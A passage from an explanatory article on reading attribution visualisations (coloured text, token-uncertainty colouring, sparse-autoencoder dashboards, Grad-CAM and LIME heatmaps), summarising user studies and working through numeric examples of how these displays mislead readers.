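where *s* is the score that the software currently displays, *s*₀ is the original score and *x*ref describes a fixed reference word. If *b* is positive, the word will seem too important, so the software makes it a little paler. If *b* is negative, the software makes it darker. It goes through the sentence many times, because changing one word's shade also changes the ranks of the others. In one of the paper's examples, "many thanks 2scompany ...", the correction makes "thanks" paler and everything else darker.

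This correction removed most of the predicted bias, often more than 90%. But the same statistical model makes the corrections and predicts the bias, so only a test with readers can show whether the correction works. The next table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings, beyond the effect of the score itself.

| Factor | Ordinary colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
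| Word length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sentence length | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment | No | Yes | No |
| Rank in the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of sentences already seen | No | No | Yes |

Bars removed the effect of word length because they stood apart from the text and all had the same width, so longer words no longer had larger marks. The bars also had a visible top and bottom, representing 1 and 0. The researchers hoped this would stop people from judging words relative to each other, but rank still had an effect.

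Colour correction did worse. The researchers count the nearly constant ratings over the session as a success, but the table shows no significant drift with ordinary colours either, so there may have been little to correct. Word length still affected ratings, but the curve was different. Sentence length and sentiment affected ratings only after the correction. A likely reason is that the software was compensating for biases from the first experiment that were weak or absent in this one. A correction that depends on the audience and the texts could easily do more harm than good, so bars seem the safer choice.

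Readers may not like bars under words. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each classify 200 research abstracts by type of study. The software marked important words with a darker background, darker letters or a longer bar underneath. The experts found bars the least helpful. For systematic reviews, for example, they rated bars 1.75 out of 5 and background colour 2.58. They also reported more frustration with bars.

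This doesn't contradict the result on word length, because the experts rated how helpful the marks were, not how important each word seemed. The group was also very small, and none of the displays impressed them much. Still, designers who replace colours with bars will probably meet some resistance. The bar charts common for SHAP values list words or features separately, which avoids cluttering the text, but readers have to look up where each word appeared.

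### How neighbouring words change a rating

The score of a single word can be hard to interpret if the word belongs to a phrase. In "New York", a reader may not know what it means for "York" to be important without "New". In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how people rate the next. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model, and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values. Word length again had an effect in both groups.

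With random scores, a neighbouring word's colour affected how important a word seemed. If the word on the left belonged to the same phrase, the rating moved towards that word's score, so a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. If the neighbour didn't belong to the same phrase, the rating moved away from its score, so a dark neighbour made the word seem less important. The researchers suggest that people look at a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other.

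With SHAP values, neighbouring words also affected the ratings, but in a different way. The word on the *right* within a phrase now had an effect, raising or lowering the rating depending on how strongly the rated word was coloured. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this happens because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. They describe their study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, so it doesn't provide a rule for correcting colours. It raises the question of whether software should colour "New York" as one unit, which they didn't test.

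### Summary or evidence?

Some software leaves out the shades and marks only a few words, as with a highlighter pen. Readers then don't have to compare shades of red, but they need to know why the software marked these words and not others.

Suppose the software marks only "disappointing" in the restaurant review. The mark alone doesn't show whether the model used "Good food". If the mark shows everything the model used, the restaurant's owner can rightly complain that the good food was left out. If it shows only evidence for a result based on the whole review, "Good food" may have counted in the restaurant's favour without being enough to change the outcome.

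In Jacovi and Goldberg's classification, marked words can be sufficient for the result whether or not they are a summary, but only a summary includes *all* the information behind the result. A developer looking for the cause of an error needs to know whether the marked words are a summary. If they are, the software either selected the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones.

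Highlighted words may not summarise the basis for a result, even when one component selects them and another classifies only those words. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the system wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. If its selecting component was trained to select the words that people would mark, it may be influenced by "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed". The second component then outputs "negative" without receiving "Iran". The highlight makes the error look innocent, although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the result.

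Systems that classify a text using only the selected words also tend to be less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg list three such systems that made 13% to 22% more errors on a commonly used collection of film reviews than comparable models that use the full text.

They propose a different order, in which the model first classifies the full text, and the software then selects some words and checks that the model gives the same output for these words alone. The highlighted words are then clearly evidence, and selecting them can't make the classification less accurate because it has already been made. But even this wouldn't necessarily expose the problem with "Iran". If "disappointed" is enough to produce "negative" by itself, it passes the check, and the reader still doesn't learn what else influenced the result. Highlighted source passages in answers about documents raise the same question.

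### The same colours for other quantities

So far, the colours have stood for influence on an output. Very similar displays are in use for at least four other quantities:

| Quantity | Coloured text | What a strong colour usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | The model's input | This word had a large influence on the output |
| Attention weight | The model's input | The model drew heavily on this word at some stage |
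| Token probability | The model's own answer | The model gave this word a low probability |
| Activation | Any text given to the model | One internal feature has a high value here |
| Word statistics | A document | This word is unusually common here |

The method in the bottom row doesn't need a language model. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) presents a tool that shades words in yellow if they distinguish a document from the rest of a collection. Its developers mention the bias from word length but don't correct for it.

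In Carvallo and colleagues' medical abstracts, for example, the colours show attention weights. Each attention head in the model's last layer computes its own set of weights, and the software averaged these sets. Using another layer or combining the weights differently could have given a different picture of the same classification.

Token probabilities are easier to misread, because here the colours are on the answer and a strong colour is usually a warning. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, coloured each word in a chatbot's answers by its uncertainty, with darker red for less certain words. For words that consist of several tokens, they averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities:

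uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability).

This calculation can give a long word a lower uncertainty than an equally probable short one. Suppose the model gives both "bad" and "disappointing" a probability of 20%. If "bad" is a single token, its uncertainty is 0.8. If "disappointing" is three tokens, the first with a probability of 20% and the other two nearly certain, its uncertainty is only 0.42, because the cube root of 0.2 is 0.58. "Disappointing" is therefore shown in a much paler red.

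Villavicencio and colleagues tested the display with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI *more* often than people who saw no uncertainty information. Neither a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer nor a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the argument had this effect. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate.

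It's unclear whether the colouring was responsible, because the other two displays used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty instead of token probabilities. One possible explanation is that a few red words make the rest of the answer look reliable. But a low probability only means that the model might well have chosen another word, perhaps a synonym, and a model can give every word a high probability and still be wrong about a fact.

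White also means something different in such a display. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing texts from different language models, doesn't highlight words with a probability above about 70%, so the unmarked words are those the model was confident about, not those that had little influence, as in an attribution display.

### Highlighted tokens in feature dashboards

Activation displays are mainly for researchers who study what happens inside language models. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into many features, of which only a few can be active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. In an example from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), a model that sorts news articles by topic represents each token by 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 6,144 features,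 and eight of them are active for each token.

Researchers find out what a feature stands for by looking at a dashboard with short pieces of text in which the feature was most active. Kerrigan and colleagues' dashboard, SAEfarer, draws a coloured line under each token to show how active the feature was there. For one feature, the lines appear under tokens in descriptions of sports statistics. The dashboard also shows that the model usually predicts "Sports" for articles in which this feature is active. This helps researchers guess what the feature stands for, but several questions remain about what the highlighted tokens show.

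The highlights don't show why the feature was active. A token's activation can depend on other words in the article, including words outside the displayed excerpt. When Kerrigan and colleagues had five PhD students try the tool, the students often asked to see the whole article. If a user copies a highlighted excerpt into the dashboard's test field, the highlights may change because the rest of the article is missing.

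The colours may also be relative to each example. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing features in words, uses examples with up to 18 tokens on either side of the most active token, and marks every token with at least 60% of the highest activation in that example. The threshold is 30 if the highest activation is 50, but only 3 if the highest is 5. The same mark can therefore stand for very different activations in different examples, as with normalised heatmaps.

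The examples also don't show when a feature *fails* to become active. A feature whose dashboard is full of harmful requests may still be inactive on many other harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by having a language model write new texts similar to a feature's examples and measuring how often the feature became active. They examined 1,347 features whose examples seemed to have a very clear common theme. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

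Most of the new texts that failed to activate a feature were still good imitations. People who compared them with the original examples, without knowing where they came from, rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples. Most features with a clear theme did well, so a dashboard is often a fair guide. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and features that often stopped activating when their own examples were shortened, so the problem may be more common among features in general.

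A highlighted token doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "on" and certain verbs. From the highlights alone, a reader might think it detects prepositions or verbs, but its main effect is to make the model produce phrases such as "based on". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions written from highlighted inputs often miss such effects. Descriptions written from the words a feature makes more likely captured them better, and combining both kinds of information worked best.

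## Heatmaps laid over photographs

Networks that classify photographs also have internal features, which may become active on ears, wheels or grass. Like the highlighted tokens in a dashboard, a picture of one feature's activations shows where the feature was active but not how it affected the output. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) weights each feature's activations by the feature's effect on the score for one class, adds them up and draws the result over the photograph, typically as soft red and yellow spots on a blue background. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, and many heatmaps over photographs still use it or a close variant.

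### From feature maps to a red spot

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which turn a photograph into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature has its own map, and each cell holds the feature's activation in one part of the photograph. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, where features tend to respond to parts of objects and the maps still show where in the photograph each feature is active.

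The software first calculates a weight for each feature *k*:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *y* is the network's raw score for the chosen class. *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the activation of feature *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of cells. The gradients are for the activations in each cell rather than for the pixels, and the weight is their average. The software then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

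score(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

In this example, a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right. A toy network has only two features, floppy ears and whiskers, on a two-by-two grid. For the class "dog", ears have a weight of 2 and whiskers a weight of −1.

| Cell | Ears | Whiskers | Weighted sum | Negatives set to zero | Divided by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
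| Top left (dog's head) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Top right (cat's head) | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left (dog's body) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Bottom right (cat's body) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, turns the scores into colours and blends them with the photograph. The dog's head becomes red, its body gets a weaker colour, and the cat stays blue.

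### What gets lost on the way

Each of these steps discards information. The weight of 2 for ears could come from a gradient of 2 in all four cells, or from gradients of 5, 1, 1 and 1. In the second case, the dog score responds mainly to one cell, but Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map the same weight. The sum can also hide a conflict between features. A cell with an ear activation of 1 and a whisker activation of 2 gets a total of 0, the same as a cell where neither feature is active.

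Setting negative totals to zero removes the evidence against the class, including the −5 on the cat's head, which is the second strongest total in the table. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because negative areas probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

Leaving out the negative cells can hide a lot of evidence. Some networks average each feature map and add up the weighted averages. If the toy network did this, its dog score would be the average of the four weighted sums, (8 − 5 + 3 − 1) / 4 = 1.25. The positive cells alone would give 11 / 4 = 2.75. The heatmap therefore shows the evidence for "dog" but omits the evidence against it, which cancels more than half of the positive total. Other heatmaps keep both positive and negative values.

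In a SHAP chart, blue marks a feature that lowers the output, but on a typical Grad-CAM picture it marks anything from no effect to strong evidence against the class. The colour that marks evidence for the class can also change within a single figure. One figure by Selvaraju and colleagues puts Grad-CAM maps, where red marks a high score for the class, next to maps made by covering parts of the photograph, where blue marks the evidence for it.

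Enlarging the grid hides how coarse it is. For the networks in the original paper, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels on a photograph of 224 by 224. The software fills these squares by blending between neighbouring cells. The soft outline of a red spot comes from this blending, so it can't show whether the network used a dog's ear or the fence behind it. A cell's activation also usually depends on more of the photograph than the square it covers.

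To compare Grad-CAM with methods that locate objects, Selvaraju and colleagues had to turn its highlighted areas into boxes. They kept everything above 15% of the highest score and drew a box around the largest connected area. With one standard network, either the class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of the photographs. The network's first choice of class was wrong for 30.4%, and the other 26.1% had the right class but a poor box.

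A heatmap's colours and blending can suggest differences that aren't in the scores. Rainbow scales can create apparent borders where the scores change smoothly, and a red car under a semi-transparent heatmap may look important just because it is red.

Grad-CAM heatmaps showed only fairly weak agreement with the effect of covering parts of a photograph, although most readers probably take a red area to mean that covering it would lower the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on 2,510 photographs by covering one patch at a time and comparing the change in the score with the heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relationship. The older methods in the comparison did worse, with correlations from 0.168 to 0.220.

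### Two equally red spots

In the toy example, the highest score was 8.0. Now take a second photograph in which both features are only a hundredth as active in every cell, with the same weights. The scores are 0.08 for the top left, 0.03 for the bottom left and 0 for the other two cells. Software that divides each map by its own highest score produces this:

| | Highest raw score | Dog's head after scaling | Dog's body after scaling |
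|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 8.0 | 1 (full red) | 0.38 |
| Second photograph | 0.08 | 1 (full red) | 0.38 |

The two heatmaps are identical. A reader who compares them will probably think the network found equally strong evidence for a dog in both photographs, although the scores differ by a factor of 100. Within each photograph, the colours still correctly show that the head scored higher than the body.

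The absolute strength of a map can help show whether a class is present. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's five most likely classes, some of which weren't in the photograph. If a map's highest value was below a threshold, they took this as a sign that the class was absent. A reader who has only the normalised picture can't do the same, because every map with any positive score reaches full red.

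A heatmap can show a clear spot for a class that the model considers very unlikely. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that people wouldn't notice. The network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and "boxer" (the dog breed) and "tiger cat" fell to practically zero. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as a strength of the method, and for locating animals it is. But someone who saw only the "boxer" map could easily believe that the network had recognised the dog.

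Scaling within each picture is also common in research that compares people. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes Grad-CAM maps of brain scans, which the researchers normalised within each person to make them easier to compare and then averaged by diagnostic group. This makes the locations comparable, but a person with very weak scores counts as much as one with strong scores. The maps explain the network that extracted features from the scans, and the paper makes clear that they don't describe the separate classifier that made the final decision.

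Using the same colour scale for all pictures would show differences in strength, but weak maps might look almost blank. Printing the highest raw score beside each picture avoids this, although readers would still need to know what scores are normal for the network.

### When does a heatmap fit an object?

People often judge a heatmap by whether the coloured area matches the object. Zhao and colleagues compared masks, contours and continuous colour by giving each participant 60 Grad-CAM maps. Participants chose among nine versions of each map, which differed in cut-off or colour range.

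A third of the maps spilled over the object. They covered at least 75% of the object, but no more than 25% of the highlighted area was on it. Another third covered too little. At least 75% of their highlighted area was on the object, but they covered no more than 25% of the object. The rest were in between. Participants were more forgiving when a map covered the object but spilled over, accepting an average of 3.59 of the nine versions, compared with 2.41 when it covered too little. This preference was clearer with contours and continuous colour than with masks.

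The type of display made no significant difference by itself, but it changed how much people rewarded a better match:

| Display | Extra versions accepted per unit of IoU | Extra versions if IoU rises from 0.2 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Contour lines | 8.53 | 1.7 |
| Continuous colour | 7.96 | 1.6 |
| Mask | 4.36 | 0.9 |

The difference between contours and continuous colour wasn't significant, though participants found contours more mentally demanding. Zhao and colleagues think people used the extra detail to discount weakly coloured areas, which a mask shows as fully highlighted.

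When a map spilled over the object, people also preferred a higher cut-off, which shrinks the visible area. A designer can therefore make the same scores appear to match the object better by colouring fewer of them.

The experiment only tested whether people thought a map matched an object. Tolerating highlighting that spills past the object could be risky when people use the map to check a model. If a heatmap covers a dog and the watermark next to it, people may accept the map because the dog is highlighted in red, and overlook that the model might be relying on the watermark.

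### "Where" is not "what"

Even a heatmap that fits the object perfectly doesn't show what the model did with that region. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The husky map seems convincing on its own because it highlights the dog, but the similar flute map shows that it can't explain why the model chose one class over the other.

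Rudin criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct class. Some methods mostly highlight edges, so they could produce the same reassuring map for every class, even if the model were always wrong. Other methods produce maps that differ by class. In the Grad-CAM paper, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each highlight the matching animal in a photograph of both. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlights its red lower part and the map for "yellow" its yellow cap. To judge how specific a map is, readers need to see the map for at least one other class, which takes little extra work to produce.

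Newer models that compare photographs with text have a related problem. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, describe heatmaps that highlight a dog when the text is "cat". These models represent each text as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and related words have arrows that point in similar directions. If the heatmap depends linearly on the text vector, as the researchers assume, then

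map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + remainder,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If the vectors were at right angles, cos θ would be 0 and the "dog" map would drop out. But across all pairs of 1,000 common image classes, the average was 0.59. On average, then, a map for one class contains more than half of the map for another, although the remainder can strengthen it or partly cancel it. After normalisation, even a faint copy of the "dog" map can become full red.

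Bilgiç and colleagues propose removing from the text vector whatever it shares with a list of other concepts before making the map. This should make the "cat" map more specific to cats, but someone has to choose the list. The map still shows only a location, so a red spot on a cat's head could reflect its ears, fur texture or colour.

### What people learned from the maps

Two experiments tested whether people can work out from heatmaps what a model relies on. Both used older networks, but this matters little for how people read the heatmaps.

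In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. For one network, the caption always matched the photograph, so the network could learn to read "cab" instead of recognising a cab. For another, the caption was random, so it didn't help identify what was in the photograph. To find out what each network relied on, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that needed them would do badly.

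Fifty people then looked at photographs with heatmaps from these two networks, four at a time, and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. They correctly judged which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

For cabs, both networks relied more on the image, but people thought the caption was more important to the network trained on matching captions and saw no clear difference for the other network. The experiment used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other didn't.

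These methods map individual pixels in fine detail, so the 52% figure doesn't apply directly to Grad-CAM. Letters have many sharp edges, which may stand out in a fine-grained map even if the network hardly uses them. Grad-CAM's blurrier highlights might not solve the problem, though, because people would still have to judge whether a small, bright caption outweighs a large, paler cab.

The second experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half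 the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a share.

Participants with heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and the heatmaps didn't make people more confident. A bar chart of the network's scores for different classes had no significant effect.

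The maps had a much stronger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as an animal's legs, tail or outline, compared with 54.6% without. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as the background or colours. Heatmaps' effect is useful if the network does rely on legs and tails. But a heatmap can't highlight low contrast or poor lighting, which affect the whole photograph, so it may draw attention away from them.

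The maps also did little to explain why the network missed an animal, because they highlighted hardly anything in those cases. Across all participants, people correctly predicted the network's result 79.4% of the time when it correctly found the animal, but less than half the time when it made a mistake. They overestimated how often the network would be right, predicting a correct result in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these types of result.

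A bad heatmap can be worse than none. In an experiment in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some participants saw heatmaps calculated from the photograph alone. They were worse at predicting the model's decisions than people who had no heatmaps. Readers evidently try to learn something from a heatmap even when it contains no information about the model.

### Can heatmaps expose gross errors?

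Heatmaps can reveal that a model relies on something absurd, even if they can't explain its decision. Even Rudin accepts that they can show which parts of a photograph a classifier doesn't use.

The classic example is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that labelled an animal "wolf" if the bottom of the photograph had snow or a light background, and "husky" otherwise. Graduate students first saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same predictions with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches of the photograph that mattered to each prediction. The explanations rightly lowered their trust in the classifier. But the group was small, and all the students had taken a machine learning course. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that the classifier had only two classes and one obvious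 bias, so the result may not carry over to more complex models.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a less obvious bias. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was only 82%. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs the same, and accuracy rose to 90%.

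The heatmaps correctly suggested to the researchers that the network had learned a gender stereotype, but didn't prove it. Red over a face could instead mean that the network relied on glasses or a surgical mask. The researchers also based their conclusion on the network's mistakes, such as classifying female doctors as nurses, and on the counts of men and women in the training photographs.

People who didn't build the model can sometimes use heatmaps too. In another test by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 crowdworkers compared two networks, one more accurate than the other, on photographs that both had classified correctly, so the workers had only the heatmaps to judge by. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured the more accurate network, the average rating was 1.27. The test used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a finer one to bring out details such as stripes,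 so ordinary heatmaps, which show only soft spots, might do less well.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a newer test that measures the maps without human readers. It uses a network trained on images with a small marker in one corner. The network's accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. When the marker was present, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on it. When the marker was absent, the strongest point still fell on the same corner 92% of the time. A reader who saw a red spot on that empty corner would be right to be suspicious.

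If a heatmap marks a watermark in red, that is a reason to test whether the model relies on it, for example by removing the watermark and checking whether the output changes. It isn't proof of a shortcut, because in an experiment by Clark and colleagues, heatmaps highlighted a watermark even for networks that had never learned to use it.

Finding a flaw that affects a whole model is also easier than finding a single wrong prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps could reveal individual errors on chest X-rays. They trained two networks on data from one American hospital and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so a warning sign would have been useful.

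The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. If the chest takes up half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, the value is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map that spreads its scores evenly gets 1. They checked how often a correct finding had a higher value than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. At the original hospital, the results were 48% and 52% for the two networks. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the cut-off for reporting a finding, did better, at 65% and 66%.

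Combining the heatmap measure with confidence hardly improved error detection, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point. For one network, the relationship reversed: with confidence held constant, findings whose heatmaps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often correct in Vietnam. A rule learned at the original hospital therefore made error detection worse in Vietnam.

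The test was purely computational, and concentration on the chest is a crude measure. A map that highlights the wrong lung still scores highly, even though a doctor might notice the mistake. But a reader who only checks whether the red area is in a sensible place is using much the same test as Chapagai and colleagues. For the network whose relationship reversed, 57% of the reported findings in Vietnam were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most chest-focused heatmaps would have reduced this to 50%, compared with 42% for keeping the half with the highest confidence.

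## Positive and negative areas in one image

Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so its map for "dog" leaves out any evidence against "dog", such as a cat in the same photograph. Other displays show negative evidence too. LIME colours whole patches of a photograph, often green if they raise the output and red if they lower it. Signed pixel maps colour each pixel on a diverging scale, often with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones.

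The colours for positive and negative areas are only conventions, and they vary between papers. *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (2020) describes LIME patches in green and red, while *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) uses blue for patches that support the correct class and red for those that oppose it. The second paper's colours are the reverse of SHAP's, so a reader used to SHAP charts could read every patch the wrong way round.

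### How LIME scores a patch

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. It then makes many copies of the photograph, covers a random selection of patches in each, and records the model's output for every copy. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives 50 patches and 1,000 copies as the default settings. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more:

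*p* ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

*p* is the probability of the chosen class, and *zₖ* is 1 if patch *k* is visible and 0 if it is covered. The weight *wₖ* is the patch's attribution score, which applies to every pixel in the patch. The constant *b* estimates the output when every patch is covered.

Suppose a model has only two classes, "dog" and "cat". It gives "dog" a probability of 0.65 for a photograph that contains both animals, and 0.45 when the whole photograph is replaced with grey. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the patches' effects add up exactly.

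| Patch | Probability of "dog" if only this patch is grey | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.35 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Dog's body | 0.55 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Lawn | 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Fence | 0.70 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Cat's head | 0.85 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Unlike a SHAP value, a LIME weight can be read as a rough estimate of how much covering the patch would change the model's output. LIME's documentation, in a copy of its code on uithub, gives the example of a text that a model classifies as "atheism" with a probability of 0.57. Two words have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and removing both lowers the probability to about 0.31, which matches 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12. The estimate is only reliable if LIME's linear model fits the original model well, and it may be wrong if the original model depends on two patches together.

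### Three reasons for a negative patch

In the map for "dog", the cat's head is red, which marks it as evidence against "dog". With two classes, this is the same as evidence for "cat". With three or more, the map, like a SHAP chart, doesn't show which other class the area supports. LIME's bar charts reflect this difference: for a two-class model, they label each side with a class name, but for a model with more classes, they label the negative side "NOT" followed by the name of the class.

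A patch can also be red without affecting the network's raw score for "dog". Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", which most classifiers would convert into a probability of e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 for "dog". Covering the cat's head lowers the "cat" score to −1 and leaves the "dog" score at 2. The probability of "dog" rises to 0.95, so LIME gives the cat's head a negative weight. A map of the raw "dog" score would leave the head uncoloured. Other patches do lower the "dog" score itself, as a bookshelf might if the network has learned that dogs rarely sit on bookshelves, and a LIME map looks the same in both cases.

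The third possible reason is the colour used to cover the patch. Covering the fence in grey raises the probability of "dog" to 0.70, which gives the fence a weight of −0.05. If the model associates large dark shapes with cats, covering the fence in black might lower the probability to 0.60. The fence would then have a weight of +0.05 and appear green instead of red, even though the image and model are the same.

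This colour varies between programs. AUCMEDI, a library for medical images, sets it to 0, which is usually black. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* argues that photographs with greyed-out patches are unrealistic, and proposes a version of LIME in which a second model fills the gaps with a plausible background. The weight then measures the effect of the fence relative to whatever that model generates in its place.

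### When white doesn't mean unimportant

The same problem affects signed pixel maps. Integrated gradients scores each pixel as

score = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient,

where the average is over the steps from the baseline image to the photograph. Like the black ball that some gradient maps never highlight, a pixel with the same value as the baseline scores 0, however strongly the model responds to it.

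For example, suppose a dark nose is a sign of a dog, and the "dog" score falls steadily by 0.6 as one pixel on the nose goes from black (0) to white (1). The gradient is then −0.6 throughout. Black, grey and white baselines give this pixel the following scores:

| Pixel on the nose | Black baseline | Grey baseline | White baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Grey (0.5) | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
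| White (1) | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |

A black pixel at the nose is the strongest evidence for "dog" that a pixel there can provide. With a black baseline, it still gets 0 and stays white on the map, like a pixel that has no effect on the model's output. A grey pixel there is blue with a black baseline and red with a white one. Both colours are correct, because grey is weaker evidence than black but stronger than white. The legend "red supports the class" is therefore incomplete without "compared with a white image". Redrawing the map with a second baseline would reveal many of the hidden pixels.

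Layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP can also produce signed maps. But a map without any blue doesn't always mean there was no evidence against the class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that Deep Taylor Decomposition produces only positive maps because it assumes there is no negative evidence, and finds that this assumption was wrong for the tasks it examined.

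### Who draws the outline of a patch?

LIME divides an image into patches before it covers any of them. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) explains that the default method, quickshift, groups pixels by three colour values and two coordinates, without using the classifier. The classifier affects only the weight of each patch, and hence its colour. The patches' sharp edges often follow the edge of an ear or a wheel, but this doesn't show that the model recognised exactly that part.

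If a dog's brown ear and a brown fence are in the same patch, they get the same colour, even if the ear raises the output by 0.20 and the fence lowers it by 0.15. The patch would have a weight of about +0.05 and look nearly irrelevant. Readers may well overrate large patches, as they did long words in coloured text. For example, a patch of sky with a weight of 0.10 has the same colour as an eye with the same weight but covers far more of the picture.

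*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared quickshift with three other ways of dividing images, using biological data. The areas that LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the method. Quickshift gave the worst match to the areas a person had marked, and a method called Compact-Watershed gave the best. Compact-Watershed isn't necessarily more faithful to the model, which may have used different areas than the person did. The same classifier can therefore seem more or less sensible depending on how the image is divided for LIME, which is a setting separate from the classifier.

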